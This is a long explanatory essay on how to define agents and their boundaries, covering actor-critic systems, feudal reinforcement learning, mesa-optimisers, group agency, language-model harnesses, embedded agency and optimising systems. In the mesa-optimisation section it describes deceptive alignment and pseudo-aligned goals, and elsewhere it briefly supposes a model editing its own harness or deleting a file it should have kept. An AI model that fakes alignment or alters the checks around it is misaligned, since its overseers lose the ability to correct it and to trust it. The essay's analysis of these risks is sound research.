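The actor's utility is Y, so it looks for the action that the critic scores highest. The critic's utility is W, so it tries to make its score accurate. Neither has the reward itself as its utility.

Suppose going left brings a reward of 1 and going right brings 3. An accurate critic gives scores of 1 and 3, the actor goes right, and W is 0. Now we change the world so that going right brings 0. If we hold the scores fixed, the actor still goes right, because 3 is the higher score, and W falls to −9. Once the critic learns of the change, it lowers the score for going right, and the actor goes left. The critic responds directly to the change, while the actor responds only to the critic's scores. The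 causal algorithms described earlier therefore find two agents with different utilities.

The critic's scores are the only part of the environment that matters for the actor, since the state and the reward have no effect on Y. The actor is in turn part of the critic's environment, where it links the critic's scores to the reward.

A coarser diagram leaves out some of the variables and shows a single agent, which chooses an action to influence the state and the reward. Kenton and colleagues regard this diagram as accurate too. But they warn against a third diagram, which treats the critic, but not the actor, as an agent. This looks reasonable because the actor only follows advice. But in that diagram, neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from the critic's scores to its utility, so the usual analysis wrongly implies that the system isn't trying to influence either of them. Paul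 Christiano, an AI safety researcher, prompted the warning by raising a doubt about this way of analysing incentives.

The correct two-agent diagram doesn't immediately give the right answer either, because the usual analysis works only for a single agent. Kenton and colleagues say that a new concept of incentives would have to capture the joint influence of the actor and critic. Until someone develops such a concept, the coarse diagram is the better guide to what the whole system is trying to influence.

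The coarse diagram also relies on the critic accurately estimating each action's average reward. Suppose going left always brings 1, while going right brings 0 or 6 with equal chance. An accurate critic scores going right at 3, which always differs from the actual reward by 3, so W is −9. If it scored going right at 0 instead, the actor would go left, and W would be 0. A critic that chose its scores purely to maximise W would therefore steer the actor away from going right, the better option, because its reward is harder to predict. Ordinary training doesn't directly encourage this, because it corrects the scores of actions already taken and doesn't reward the critic for changing which action comes next. So whether the whole system seeks reward depends on how its parts learn as well as on their utilities.

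### Managers and workers

The critic advises the actor but doesn't set its task. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993), Dayan and Hinton described a system in which each layer sets the task of the layer below. The system must find a hidden goal in a maze. They divided the maze into quarters, each quarter into smaller quarters, and so on down to single squares. Each region has a manager, which gives orders to the managers of the four smaller regions inside it. An order is either to move north, south, east or west into another region or to search for the goal within the current one. The top manager can only order a search, and the lowest managers can only order single moves. Only one body moves through the maze, so each step it takes is part of an action at every level.

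Two rules govern the layers. Under *reward hiding*, a manager rewards the layer below for obeying its orders, whether or not this helps reach the goal. If a manager orders a move south when the goal is to the north, the worker is rewarded only for going south, even if it finds the goal by going north. Lower layers can therefore become good at moving around before the system has ever found the goal. Under *information hiding*, a worker doesn't see the order its manager received, and the layer above the manager doesn't see how the manager carried out that order.

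The whole system aims to find the goal, but a worker aims only to do what it is told. It doesn't need to understand its orders at first. Dayan and Hinton say that an order's meaning for a worker is how it affects the worker's choices.

The manager is part of the worker's environment because it gives the worker orders and rewards. Sutton and Barto put the reward outside the agent because it defines the agent's task. Here the worker's reward is outside the worker but inside the system as a whole. The worker is also part of the manager's environment, much as motors are part of the environment of a program that drives a robot. The manager's orders are actions that may fail. They fail less often as the worker learns, so the manager faces a changing environment, as Ann did when Ben was learning. Dayan and Hinton reduce this problem by letting a manager learn from a move only if every layer below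 did as ordered. Without this rule, a good order might look bad because an untrained worker carried it out poorly.

They compared the system with a standard learner without layers in a 32-by-32-square maze. The layered system was slower at first, partly because it had to learn not to give impossible orders, but it later became much faster at reaching the goal. The pattern was similar when they moved the goal. They advise caution about the comparison because they made little effort to tune either learner. The layered system also learned moves it didn't yet need, such as how to go east from one quarter of the maze to the next.

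The layers also have drawbacks. From one square, the system went north when south would have been better, because of where the regions were divided. A worker that was told the order its manager had received could sometimes take a shortcut, but if every worker had all the information, each would face a problem as large as the whole maze. Dayan and Hinton are more worried that a manager is told only which region the body is in, when what happens next may depend on finer detail, such as which side of a barrier the body is on. The manager may then be unable to tell different situations apart, which they warn can make the problem insoluble.

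### An optimiser that nobody designed

Dayan and Hinton wrote the layers into their program, so they knew what each one was for. But training might produce a second layer that nobody planned. A training algorithm searches for a program that does well at a task, and the program it finds may itself work by searching. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) call the training algorithm the *base optimiser* and a learned program of this kind a *mesa-optimiser*.

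"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective represented explicitly inside the system. A bottle cap succeeds in keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because the person who designed it did the searching. If a neural network works by searching, the network itself is the mesa-optimiser, rather than a smaller agent hidden somewhere inside it.

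The base objective is the standard that training uses to choose between programs, and the mesa-objective is the standard that the learned program uses to choose between its outputs. Programmers specify only the base objective. In an example from the paper, a program gets a reward for reaching a door, and every door in the training mazes is red, so a program that aims for doors and one that aims for red things earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that aren't doors, the trained program may go to a door, or it may go just as skilfully to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call a program *pseudo-aligned* if its mesa-objective matches the base objective only in situations like those it has already met.

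They expect training to favour a searching program when situations vary so much that ready-made responses can't cover them. Their toy model measures optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the number of candidates. Training has P bits to spend and N kinds of situation to prepare for, each of which needs a different policy. It costs f(x) bits to produce a program that can do x bits of searching for itself in any situation, and training divides the rest among the N situations. The total for each situation is

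(P − f(x))/N + x

If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the best total for two kinds of situation comes from 1 bit of searching and about 5,000 bits of preparation by training. With 100 kinds, it comes from 50 bits of searching and 75 of preparation. With 200, all 100 bits come from searching. Hubinger and colleagues say that the model rests on many questionable assumptions and offer it only as a sketch.

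They also expect pressure for short programs to favour searching, because a general method for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Larger networks, memory and tasks that involve predicting people should also favour it, while a penalty on running time should discourage it. Training usually improves a program in small steps, so it can reach a searching program only if nearly every step along the way helps. Noughts and crosses needs no searching program, since simple rules are enough for perfect play.

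These arguments were theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues expected mesa-optimisation mainly in more advanced systems and wrote that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimisers. We can't infer from this whether the much more capable systems built since then do. Failing the red-door test would not by itself show that a program searches, because a program that followed the rule "head for red things" would also fail without searching for anything. To show that, we would have to look inside the program. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues thought this would be hard because researchers had only limited ways to interpret neural networks and no precise general definition of an optimiser.

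A mesa-optimiser is a trained network that itself searches through possible plans, whereas Kenton and colleagues' test for agency is whether a system would change its choices if its actions had different effects. A network could be a mesa-optimiser and still fail the test, because once its weights are frozen it may go on planning with an outdated model of the world. A simple learner can pass the test without searching through any plans.

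Training alters the network, but for a capable enough network, training could also be part of the environment, since what the network does affects how training changes it. Hubinger and colleagues describe an extreme possibility called *deceptive alignment*, in which the network learns what the base objective is and pursues it only as a means to some other end.

### Judges and their court

Everyone accepts that the people who make up a court are agents, but it is less clear whether the court itself is one. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups are literally agents in their own right. Part of the case for this view is that a group's judgement can differ from that of most of its members.

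*Groups with Minds of Their Own* gives the example of three judges who must decide whether to grant a retrial. The rules require one if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or if someone forced the appellant to confess.

| | Inadmissible evidence? | Forced confession? | Retrial? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | No | Yes |
| Judge B | No | Yes | Yes |
| Judge C | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

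Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers aren't, because a majority rejects each of the two grounds for a retrial and two of the three judges still vote to grant one. The appellant gets a retrial if the court counts only the votes on the retrial, but not if it votes on each ground and then applies the rule.

If Judge B had agreed with Judge A on everything, the vote on the retrial would still be two to one, but the majority would find that the evidence was inadmissible, and a court that decided by the grounds would grant the retrial. So we can't work out this court's verdict from its members' views on the retrial without also knowing their views on the grounds. All the votes, together with the procedure, still determine the verdict, so the court doesn't need a mind beyond those of its members to reach it.

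List and Pettit proved that no procedure meeting a short list of minimal conditions can turn every set of individual judgements on connected questions into a consistent set of group judgements. To act on consistent reasons, a group will therefore sometimes have to overrule a majority of its members, which gives some sense to the idea that the group has a view of its own.

Critics reply that members also act strategically. If the court decides by voting on the grounds, Judge B can get a retrial by claiming to believe that the evidence was inadmissible. That gives this ground two votes, so the court grants the retrial. For Judge B, the other judges and the procedure are an environment to exploit. We can't explain the court's finding about the evidence from the court's reasons alone, because no majority of the judges believes it.

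I don't think this rules out the court being an agent. A lawyer deciding whether to appeal may do well to treat it as one and predict its verdict from its past reasoning. But explaining why the court made a strange finding requires looking at the judges, just as explaining why a learning program went right requires looking at the critic's scores.

### Towards a theory of agents at several scales

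These examples come from different fields and use different mathematics. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Kulveit called for a single theory of agents made of agents, and compared the present situation to the study of conflict before game theory. He wants the theory to represent agents at every level by the same kind of object, one that has something like goals and beliefs. He also wants it to be able to describe real situations, such as conflicts between levels or a larger agent that gains agency at the expense of its members.

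The judges' voting procedure fails the first requirement because it takes in judges and produces a verdict, which isn't an agent. Kulveit thinks Cartesian frames are roughly the right direction but are better suited to actions than to goals or beliefs.

Kulveit counts a collection of agents as an agent itself if the intentional stance is useful for predicting it. The stance is often useful for a company, but probably not for a crowd in a shopping centre. The larger agent needn't be the more powerful one. A university's tea appreciation society has some agency, but less than any of its members.

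A comment on Kulveit's post gives a small model of the difference between a crowd and a group. In the model, a decision has *intent* if some combination of beliefs and utilities would make it better than every alternative. Suppose two players can each choose heads, choose tails or toss a coin, and both toss. Each toss can have intent. For example, one player may want to match the other and believe that the other will somehow pick the opposite side unless she tosses, so tossing is her only chance of a match.

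The pair's joint decision can't have intent, even though both players do. Two coin tosses produce each of the four possible results a quarter of the time, so their expected utility is the average of the four results' utilities. That average can't be higher than all four, so at least one definite pair of choices is always at least as good as tossing the coins. If both players made definite choices, the pair could have intent too.

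Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, meet Kulveit's first requirement by representing every agent as a set of probabilities for possible outcomes. An agent gives high probability to the outcomes it favours, and its utility for an outcome o is the logarithm of the probability it gives to o. They chose logarithms because developers train most modern neural networks to maximise the log-probability of their training data. To combine agents, we multiply their probabilities after raising each to the power of that agent's weight:

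P(o) = (1/Z) × P₁(o)^β₁ × P₂(o)^β₂ × …

The weights β add up to 1, and Z rescales the combined values so that they also add up to 1. This gives another set of probabilities, which can be part of a still larger agent. A member gains from joining if its expected utility is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

For example, suppose two parts of a person's mind favour different ways to spend an evening, and each has a weight of one half:

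| Outcome | First part | Second part | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing friends | 90% | 90% | 93.75% |
| Reading | 9% | 1% | 3.125% |
| Dancing | 1% | 9% | 3.125% |

Each part's expected utility rises from about −0.36 to −0.32. Simply averaging the probabilities would give 90%, 5% and 5%, and would lower each part's expected utility to about −0.45. Lee and colleagues prove that simple averaging can never benefit one member without harming another.

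They also prove that even the multiplying method can't do this when there are only two outcomes, because the combined probability lies between the two members' own. If both favour the same outcome, the one that favours it more strongly loses, and if they favour different outcomes, both lose. With a third outcome, both can gain by giving up outcomes that only one of them likes, as in our example.

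However, part of this gain has little to do with cooperation. The first part of the mind could raise its expected utility to about −0.11 on its own, by always choosing to see friends. An agent's probabilities usually don't maximize its expected utility, so it can gain from a merger just because the merger makes it more decisive.

Lee and colleagues add that if an agent gains from joining a group, the smaller agents inside it don't necessarily gain. Kulveit wants a theory to describe this kind of conflict between levels. But in Lee and colleagues' model, the members have fixed probabilities and weights. They can lose from a merger, but they can't bargain or misreport what they want, as Judge B did.

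### Which part of a language-model system is the agent?

When a language model does tasks on a computer, at least three things could be the agent. The first is the model's weights, the numbers set during training. Lee and colleagues describe the model as an agent that observes the text so far and acts by choosing the next token (a word or part of one).

The second is the model together with its *harness*, the surrounding program that selects what the model sees, carries out its actions, stores results and checks for errors. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) defines a language-model agent this way. The paper doesn't count the model alone as an agent, because the model doesn't determine what it can observe, which actions it may take or where its long-term memory is stored. It cites evidence that a better interface can make the same model substantially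 better at software tasks.

The third is the character that the model plays, such as a helpful assistant. Lee and colleagues use their theory to study a benevolent character, "Luigi", and its hostile counterpart, "Waluigi". They prove that, in their theory, drawing out Luigi also induces Waluigi. They also prove that drawing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces misalignment more, to a first approximation, than only reinforcing Luigi. These are theorems about probabilities, so experiments are needed to show whether real language models behave this way.

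If the weights are the agent, the harness is part of its environment. If the agent includes the harness, the environment starts with the files, websites and people the system deals with. If the character is the agent, its environment is the conversation, and the weights produce its behaviour. Suppose the system deletes a file it should have kept. Its developers could retrain the weights, remove the harness's permission to delete files, or rewrite the instructions that describe the character. Removing the permission would protect the file even if the model still tried to delete it.

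## Can goal-directed behaviour be described without a boundary?

If a language model can edit files, it may be able to edit its harness. Such an edit would change part of the process that selects the model's next action. The loop between agent and environment can't represent this, because in it the environment affects the agent only through what the agent observes. We could move the boundary again, but some researchers think the boundary itself causes the problem.

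### An agent inside its own world

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, compare two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He can affect the game only through the controller, and he can observe it only on the screen. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change, which makes her different in four ways:

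- She has no well-defined channels for input and output.
- She is smaller than her world, so she can't hold a complete model of it.
- She can reason about herself and try to improve herself.
- She consists of the same kind of parts as everything else, so some of those parts may work against her.

These differences overlap. For example, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her. Suppose she plays one round of the prisoner's dilemma, with the same points as before, against a copy with the same program and experiences. If she counts the copy as part of her environment, defecting is better whatever the copy does, because she gets 5 instead of 3 if it cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if it defects. If she counts both copies as herself, they will make the same choice, so she gets 3 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Demski and Garrabrant point out that what she thinks she controls depends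 on where she draws the boundary around herself.

The standard theory of agents like Alexei is Marcus Hutter's AIXI. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, weights a program of ℓ bits by 2^(−ℓ) so that shorter programs count more, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer program can run AIXI, so AIXI doesn't consider environments that contain another AIXI. Theorems that assume it considers the true environment therefore don't apply there, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) studies a version that explains its own actions by the same rules as its observations. The paper reports both positive and negative results for this version, which researchers had usually assumed, without proof, would fail.

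Self-knowledge causes a different problem. Suppose Emmy wants only money and can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill. If she knows for certain that she will take the $10, she can't use the ordinary formula for what to expect if she takes the $5, because the formula divides by the probability that she takes the $5, which is zero.

Demski and Garrabrant also describe a program that makes the wrong choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. It searches for proofs about how much it would get by taking each one. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 would get it more, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if the program takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets nothing".

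1. Suppose a proof of P exists. With enough time, the program finds it and takes the $5.
2. P is then true. The program does get $5, and it doesn't take the $10. In logic, an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
3. So a proof of P would make P true, and the program can prove this.
4. Löb's theorem says that if we can prove that a proof of P would make P true, we can prove P.

So a proof of P exists, and the program takes the $5. Giving the program more computing time doesn't help, since it needs that time to find the proof.

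Alexei avoids this problem because his choice isn't a fact about the game. A Cartesian frame also avoids it, by listing a world for every option, including those the agent won't take. The program is artificial, and people seem to have no trouble taking the $10, but we don't have a general account of how an agent that is part of its world should reason about the actions it won't take.

### The assumption of a fixed policy

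Alex Flint, who builds on this work, criticises the agent model for treating the environment as changing and the agent's policy as fixed. Flint accepts that the model suits a program that plays Atari games and is convenient for designing a robot vacuum cleaner, but lists a dozen ways it can mislead, for both people and machines.

Putting off a tax return can change the person who will have to decide about it later, because they may forget it or get into the habit of putting things off. It can therefore be a mistake for them to assume that their future self will judge the task just as they do now. An AI system that looks for one fixed set of values behind a person's behaviour will make a similar mistake with a child, whose values will change as they grow up.

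Suppose a robot models itself as a rule that turns observations into actions, and one of its motors is slow. Its movements won't match its predictions, and because its model of itself doesn't allow for a slow motor, it will probably look for the cause in its environment. The robot's designers can make a related mistake if they concentrate on the decision rule and neglect the sensors, motors and computer that carry it out.

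Some of these examples are more damaging than others. A policy that covers every history of inputs can include learning, as with the mouse that learned where the cheese was, and in principle it could include much of growing up. But it can't include a change that reaches the agent without passing through its observations, such as a blow to the head or an edit to its code. Flint adds that if actions and observations can modify every part of the policy, the basic theorems of reinforcement learning no longer hold.

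### Basins and targets

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, proposes that we start with the whole process and not divide it into an agent and an environment. An *optimising system* tends to move from a broad range of starting configurations to a small range of final ones, and it still does so if something disturbs it along the way. To apply this definition, we need three sets:

- The *configuration space* contains every state the system could be in.
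- The *basin of attraction* contains the starting states from which the system tends to reach its target.
- The *target set* is a smaller set within the basin, where the system ends up.

*Robustness* depends on how many kinds of disturbance the system can withstand and how large they can be. The ideas come from dynamical systems theory, where the target set is called an attractor.

The simplest example is a ball in a valley. If we move the ball or change its speed, it will still roll to the bottom. But if we replace the ball with a cube, the cube will stay where it is, and if we carry the ball over the ridge, it will roll somewhere else. Flint then adds a robot whose task is to get the ball to the bottom. The ball will now get there even if we put a barrier in its way, because the robot will lift the ball over it. But the robot adds new weaknesses, such as a wire that we could cut.

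The second example is a program that finds the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly moves it downhill on the curve (x² − 2)²:

new x = x − 0.001 × 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from 1, the estimate rises to 1.004 after the first step and then climbs toward 1.414. If we overwrite x with 8 while the program is running, the next step gives about 6.02 and the estimate comes back down to 1.414, whereas overwriting a variable would ruin most programs.

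Flint says the basin contains every number the computer can represent, which can't be right for this program. If we overwrite x with −1, it settles at −1.414. If we overwrite it with 0, the slope is zero and the program stops there. If we overwrite it with 100, the next step gives about −3,899, and the numbers keep growing until the computer can't store them. By our calculation, the program reaches 1.414 from any value between 0 and about 15.8. That is still a large basin for a single target, so the example still works.

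The third example is a tree in a sealed region 100 metres across, with soil and air. The target set contains every arrangement of the region's atoms that includes a fully grown tree, and the basin contains every arrangement with a living tree or a viable seed. We can move the soil, pull off leaves or cut off a branch, and the tree will keep growing, though its final shape may differ. Flint says the tree will grow a new trunk even if we cut through the old one at its base.

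No part of the tree seems to be doing the optimising. Even its DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell, and damaging the DNA in a few cells hardly affects the tree. *Duality* is Flint's measure of how far we can separate the part that optimises from the part it optimises. It is high for a robot moving a vase and low for a tree.

*Retargetability* measures whether a tiny change could give the system a different target. Changing a few values in the robot's memory could make it put the vase somewhere else. To make a tree grow leaves of a different shape, we would have to change the genes in all its cells. Usually, no tiny change would give the ball in the valley a different target.

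### The thermostat and its room

The earlier thermostat, which turns the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, is an example. A room that starts at 10 degrees warms to 21 and then moves back and forth between 19 and 21. A room that starts at 30 cools to 19 and then does the same. The target set is this cycle, and the basin includes every temperature from which the equipment can bring the room back to it.

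We no longer have to decide whether the heater is part of the thermostat, because the system includes both, but we still have to decide where the system ends. Flint's definition requires a physically closed system, but the room loses heat to the outdoors and the heater uses electricity. Flint suggests we could assume an outside power source or consider only a limited period.

| What we change | What happens |
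|---|---|
| Open a window for a few minutes | The room cools, then returns to 19–21 degrees |
| Turn the dial down by 2 degrees | The room settles at 17–19 degrees |
| Put a candle by the sensor that makes it read 2 degrees too high | The room settles at 17–19 degrees |
| Cut the wire to the heater | The room drifts to the outdoor temperature |

The last row is awkward for the definition. If it is 5 degrees outside, an unheated room will drift to about 5 degrees from any ordinary starting temperature, whether the window is open or shut, and it has no wire to cut. The unheated room therefore also counts as an optimising system, and it is more robust to these disturbances than the heated one. Robustness therefore does not identify what the thermostat has and the unheated room lacks.

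*The ground of optimization* treats only some optimising systems as agents. Dovetail, a research group, likewise describes an agent as a special kind of optimisation process, unlike a ball rolling into a valley. *Defining optimization* acknowledges that most definitions count any system with an attractor as optimising, although people are usually interested in optimisation because it is surprising or impressive. We still need to know what distinguishes agents from other optimising systems.

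### Which part is the agent?

Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's proposal leaves open which part of an optimising system is the agent and which part is its environment. They consider using retargetability, which they call "redirectability", to tell the two apart. But they doubt that it would identify the decisions in a causal graph, because intervening on almost any variable changes the outcome.

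In the table, turning the dial and lighting the candle are both small changes that lower the room's temperature by 2 degrees. Retargetability doesn't distinguish between them, even though most people would say that the dial is part of the thermostat and the candle is part of the room.

Flint would probably reply that we shouldn't always expect an answer. Someone who loses their liver will stop earning money, but it would be odd to conclude that the liver is trying to earn money. The essay compares asking which part of a system is the optimiser to asking whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting". This is a good reply for the tree, but a weaker one for the robot and the vase, which Flint agrees we can separate. If the robot keeps breaking vases, its owner will want to know which part to repair, and knowing that the robot and the vase form an optimising system won't help.

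### What we still have to choose

Even if we leave out the boundary between agent and environment, we still have to choose a target set. Flint says that a satellite isn't an optimising system, because it doesn't return to its old orbit if we push it. But a satellite low enough to meet some air will eventually fall, and a small push won't prevent that. If the target set is "wreckage on the ground or burnt up in the air", that satellite is an optimising system.

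The choice of variables matters too. A ball that starts higher in the valley releases more heat, so the valley ends up slightly warmer. The ball's final position doesn't depend on where it started, but the motions of the atoms do. In classical mechanics, the volume of a closed system's possible states never shrinks. The target set is small only if we keep track of the ball and ignore the heat. Flint asks us to describe systems physically, down to the arrangement of their atoms, which rules out some artificial choices of variables. But the definition also refers to the configuration of "some part of the universe", so somebody has to choose the part.

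This problem doesn't arise in the Game of Life, where different grids can lead to the same next grid. *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* uses the game to make Flint's ideas precise. A pattern p is *robust* for a property P within a set of surroundings C if, when we put p in any surroundings in C, the grid eventually has property P. One example is an "eater", which destroys gliders that hit it and then recovers. If the surroundings contain only gliders heading for the eater, the grid ends up with only the eater on it.

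An optimising system should have a large C and a small P, but the post doesn't settle how to measure their sizes. The choice can't be entirely open, because any finite pattern is robust if the surroundings contain only stray cells that die on their own. The post also suggests that robustness may conflict with retargetability. If a small change can give a pattern a new goal, its surroundings may make that change by accident, just as someone brushing past a thermostat may turn its dial.

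The Game of Life has no built-in boundary between agents and environments, and in these definitions both are patterns of cells. But to put a pattern into new surroundings, we need a "mask" that marks which cells the pattern will replace. By default, the mask covers the pattern's live cells and a one-cell border around them. We use it only to set up the grid, and after that the ordinary rule applies everywhere. We can watch an eater destroy a glider without a mask, but to ask what the same eater would do among different gliders, we have to say which cells belong to it.

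## Does frame-dependence make agency a matter of the observer's choice?

We choose the mask around an eater before we ask what the eater would do. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* argues that such choices are arbitrary, and that whether a system is an agent at all depends on them. If so, two people could disagree about whether a thermostat is an agent without either being mistaken.

### Four choices before the question

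The paper describes agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. It splits this capacity into four conditions, largely following Barandiaran and colleagues, who treat the last two as one. For each condition, it names something that we must choose before we can check whether a system meets it:

| Condition | What we must choose first | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The system is separate from its surroundings | A boundary | A person, with or without the stick they are holding |
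| It is the source of its actions | A set of causal variables | A wall that a wrecking ball knocks over |
| It has a goal | A principle for telling meaningful goals from trivial ones | A rock whose "goal" is to roll downhill |
| It adapts | Which changes in behaviour count | A fixed rule that links inputs to outputs |

A *reference frame* consists of all four choices. A system must meet every condition to be an agent, and whether it meets each one depends on a choice. The paper therefore concludes that whether a system is an agent depends on the reference frame.

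The paper concedes that the first condition may seem different from the others, because drawing a boundary selects which system we are asking about. It isn't surprising that a person and a person with a stick have different properties. But the argument also depends on the other conditions.

To explain what it means to be the source of an action, the paper contrasts a wall hit by a wrecking ball with a bird flapping its wings. We could say that the wall takes the action of falling over, but the energy came from the ball and its operator, so it seems better to say that the wall isn't the source. The bird does seem to be the source of its flapping. To make this distinction precise, the paper uses Kenton and colleagues' causal test, whose results depend on which variables we include. It claims that, in some cases, one plausible set of variables reveals an agent and another doesn't.

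Every behaviour fits some reward function, so we need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, to rule out trivial goals.

For adaptivity, the paper quotes Lotfi Zadeh, who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something, so the important question is what it is adaptive to. If we count any change in output as adapting, a policy that always gives the same action for the same input adapts whenever its input changes, but if we count only a change in the rule, it never adapts. According to the paper, a 2023 theorem by Abel and others shows that any policy can count as adaptive or not, depending on which changes in behaviour we treat as meaningful.

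The paper calls its definitions and arguments purely philosophical. It gives no mathematical definition of a reference frame, no formal proof and no rule for choosing between frames, though it suggests that predictive or explanatory power might provide such a rule.

### Does "several" mean "arbitrary"?

Even if we need a frame to ask whether something is an agent, the answer could be the same in every frame. If the wall isn't the source of its fall under any sensible set of variables, it isn't an agent, whatever boundary and goal we choose. A bacterium might likewise meet all four conditions in every sensible frame. The paper's four claims allow for such cases, since they are about "nearly all" agents or "many" systems, or say only that certain cases exist. Its conclusion, however, is about *any* measurement of agency. This is reasonable if it means that we must specify a frame before we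 measure, but the four claims don't show that the result always changes with the frame.

"Arbitrary" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the system doesn't determine the choice by itself, or that no choice is better than any other. Dennett's (1991) example in *Real Patterns* helps to separate these meanings. Someone sailing off the coast of Maine does better with an up-to-date nautical chart than with a road map of Kansas. The coast doesn't determine whether the chart should give depths in feet or metres, but that doesn't make the road map just as good. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* seems to accept this in practice, because it looks for a principle for selecting frames, and there would be no reason to do so if all frames were equally good.

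The claim about boundaries is the best supported of the four, but it does the least to make agency a matter of choice, because moving the boundary changes which system we are discussing. The claim about adaptivity is true, but Zadeh's remark doesn't make adaptivity a matter of choice. "Is Ann taller?" has no answer until we say taller than whom, but once we say "than Ben", the answer isn't up to us. Similarly, a thermostat changes its output when the temperature changes, and doesn't change its rule when somebody rewires the heater. Both statements are true for every observer, and they seem to conflict only if we shorten them to "adaptive" and "not adaptive".

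The claim about goals is harder to answer, because more observation of the same behaviour can't choose between goals that all fit it.

The claim about the source of action seems the weakest. It is only that conflicting cases exist, and the easiest way to produce one is to leave variables out of the graph. The mouse on the ice, for example, stops looking like an agent if its position is the only variable. But a graph with one variable couldn't show that any system adapts, so this result isn't evidence against the mouse being an agent.

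The wrecking ball example can be made stronger than it is in the paper. Suppose our graph contains only two variables, whether the wall falls and whether the site is clear for building. If the operator learned that knocking down the wall would block the site instead of clearing it, the operator would leave the wall standing. Whether the wall falls therefore depends on what its fall would achieve, so Kenton and colleagues' algorithms would label that variable a decision. If we add the operator's swing of the ball to the graph, the algorithms would label the swing as the decision instead.

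The adaptation in the smaller graph was real, but it was attributed to the wrong thing, the wall. Adding the operator corrected that mistake, since it would be odd to say that the wall was an agent until we noticed the operator. Some sets of variables are therefore better than others, though there may be no final correction. If the operator was only following a foreman's orders, adding those orders to the graph would again change what is labelled the agent.

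### What experiments can rule out

We can often narrow down the goals we could attribute to a system by interfering with it. The broken thermostat, for example, always outputs 20 degrees. To test whether its goal is to keep the room at that temperature, we can rewire the heating so that a setting of 20 warms the room to 25. A system with that goal would start to output a lower setting once it had time to learn about the change, but the broken thermostat will keep outputting 20.

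That rules out the interesting goal but leaves a trivial one, to output the number 20. No change to the room or the heating can rule this out, since the output is always 20. To exclude it, we need a principle, such as not counting goals that concern only a system's own outputs. The principle is part of a frame and doesn't come from the experiment, but it is easy to defend, because a goal of this kind adds nothing to a list of the outputs.

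Facts about interventions can also be the same for everyone even if people use them differently. *Is quantum mechanics merely a theory for us?* (Evans, 2025) draws on the philosopher Jenann Ismael's view of causation, in which agents divide the world, for practical purposes, into parts they can use to intervene and parts they can't. The division depends on the agent's limitations, but the structure of possibilities it divides is the same in every frame. For example, someone who can reach a thermostat's dial can use it to warm the room, and someone locked outside can still agree with them about what would happen if somebody turned it.

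### Is agency only a matter of perspective?

*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* objects that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". Whether agency is objective matters partly because people use judgements about agency to decide who or what is morally responsible. The paper warns that a system's outward performance can mislead people making these judgements. For example, the best poker player at the table may still lose because of bad luck.

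The paper therefore looks at how a system processes information, and sorts systems into three classes:

- A Class I system has no memory. Its output is its input, scaled up or down, with some noise, so we can work out the input from the output. Simple reflexes are an example.
- A Class II system changes its input in a way that we can't reverse, and may remember past inputs, but the rule it follows is fixed.
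- A Class III system also has a rule that changes in response to its own past outputs. Networks of living neurons are an example.

A Class III system has an output R_t = T_t[I_t] plus noise, where I_t is the input and T_t is the current rule. The next rule is T_{t+1} = G(T_t, R_t). The paper proposes that only Class III systems can be agents, but doesn't claim that all of them are.

Deciding which class a system belongs to also seems to require a frame. The paper puts a classical on/off thermostat in Class I. If we leave the sensor outside the thermostat, the input is the sensor's signal, "too cold" or "temperature OK", and we can work it out from the output, as Class I requires. If we include the sensor, the input is the temperature itself. "Heating on" could then mean 5 degrees or 15, so we can't recover the input, and the thermostat fits the description of Class II. The paper says that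 checking a threshold isn't enough to take a thermostat out of Class I, but its formula for Class I doesn't support this. The "thermostat" in its simulation avoids the problem only because its switch follows a fixed cycle regardless of its input, so it doesn't regulate anything.

Neither class can contain agents, so the thermostat's classification may not matter much. The line between Class II and Class III does matter, and Zadeh's point applies to it. The paper simulates a *memristor*, an electrical component whose resistance depends on the voltages applied to it in the past. The memristor is in Class II because its state changes but its rule doesn't. The paper then adds two slowly changing quantities that adjust how strongly the component responds and the level around which it responds. It counts these adjustments as changes to the rule, which puts the new component in Class III. But fixed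 equations govern the two added quantities as well. If we count them as part of the component's state, its rule never changes and it belongs in Class II.

A defender of frame-dependence can therefore reply that these critics have adopted a frame without saying so. That seems right, but the critics still have a point, because the two components behave differently whatever we call them. In the paper's test, as the signal driving both components sped up from 0.1 to 10 cycles per second, the ordinary memristor's sensitivity settled at a constant value, while the adaptive component became much more sensitive. Observers also have a reason to treat the added quantities as part of the rule, because these quantities track averages over much longer times than the component's other changes take. Such a gap in timescales, where it exists, gives observers a shared reason to draw the line in the same place.

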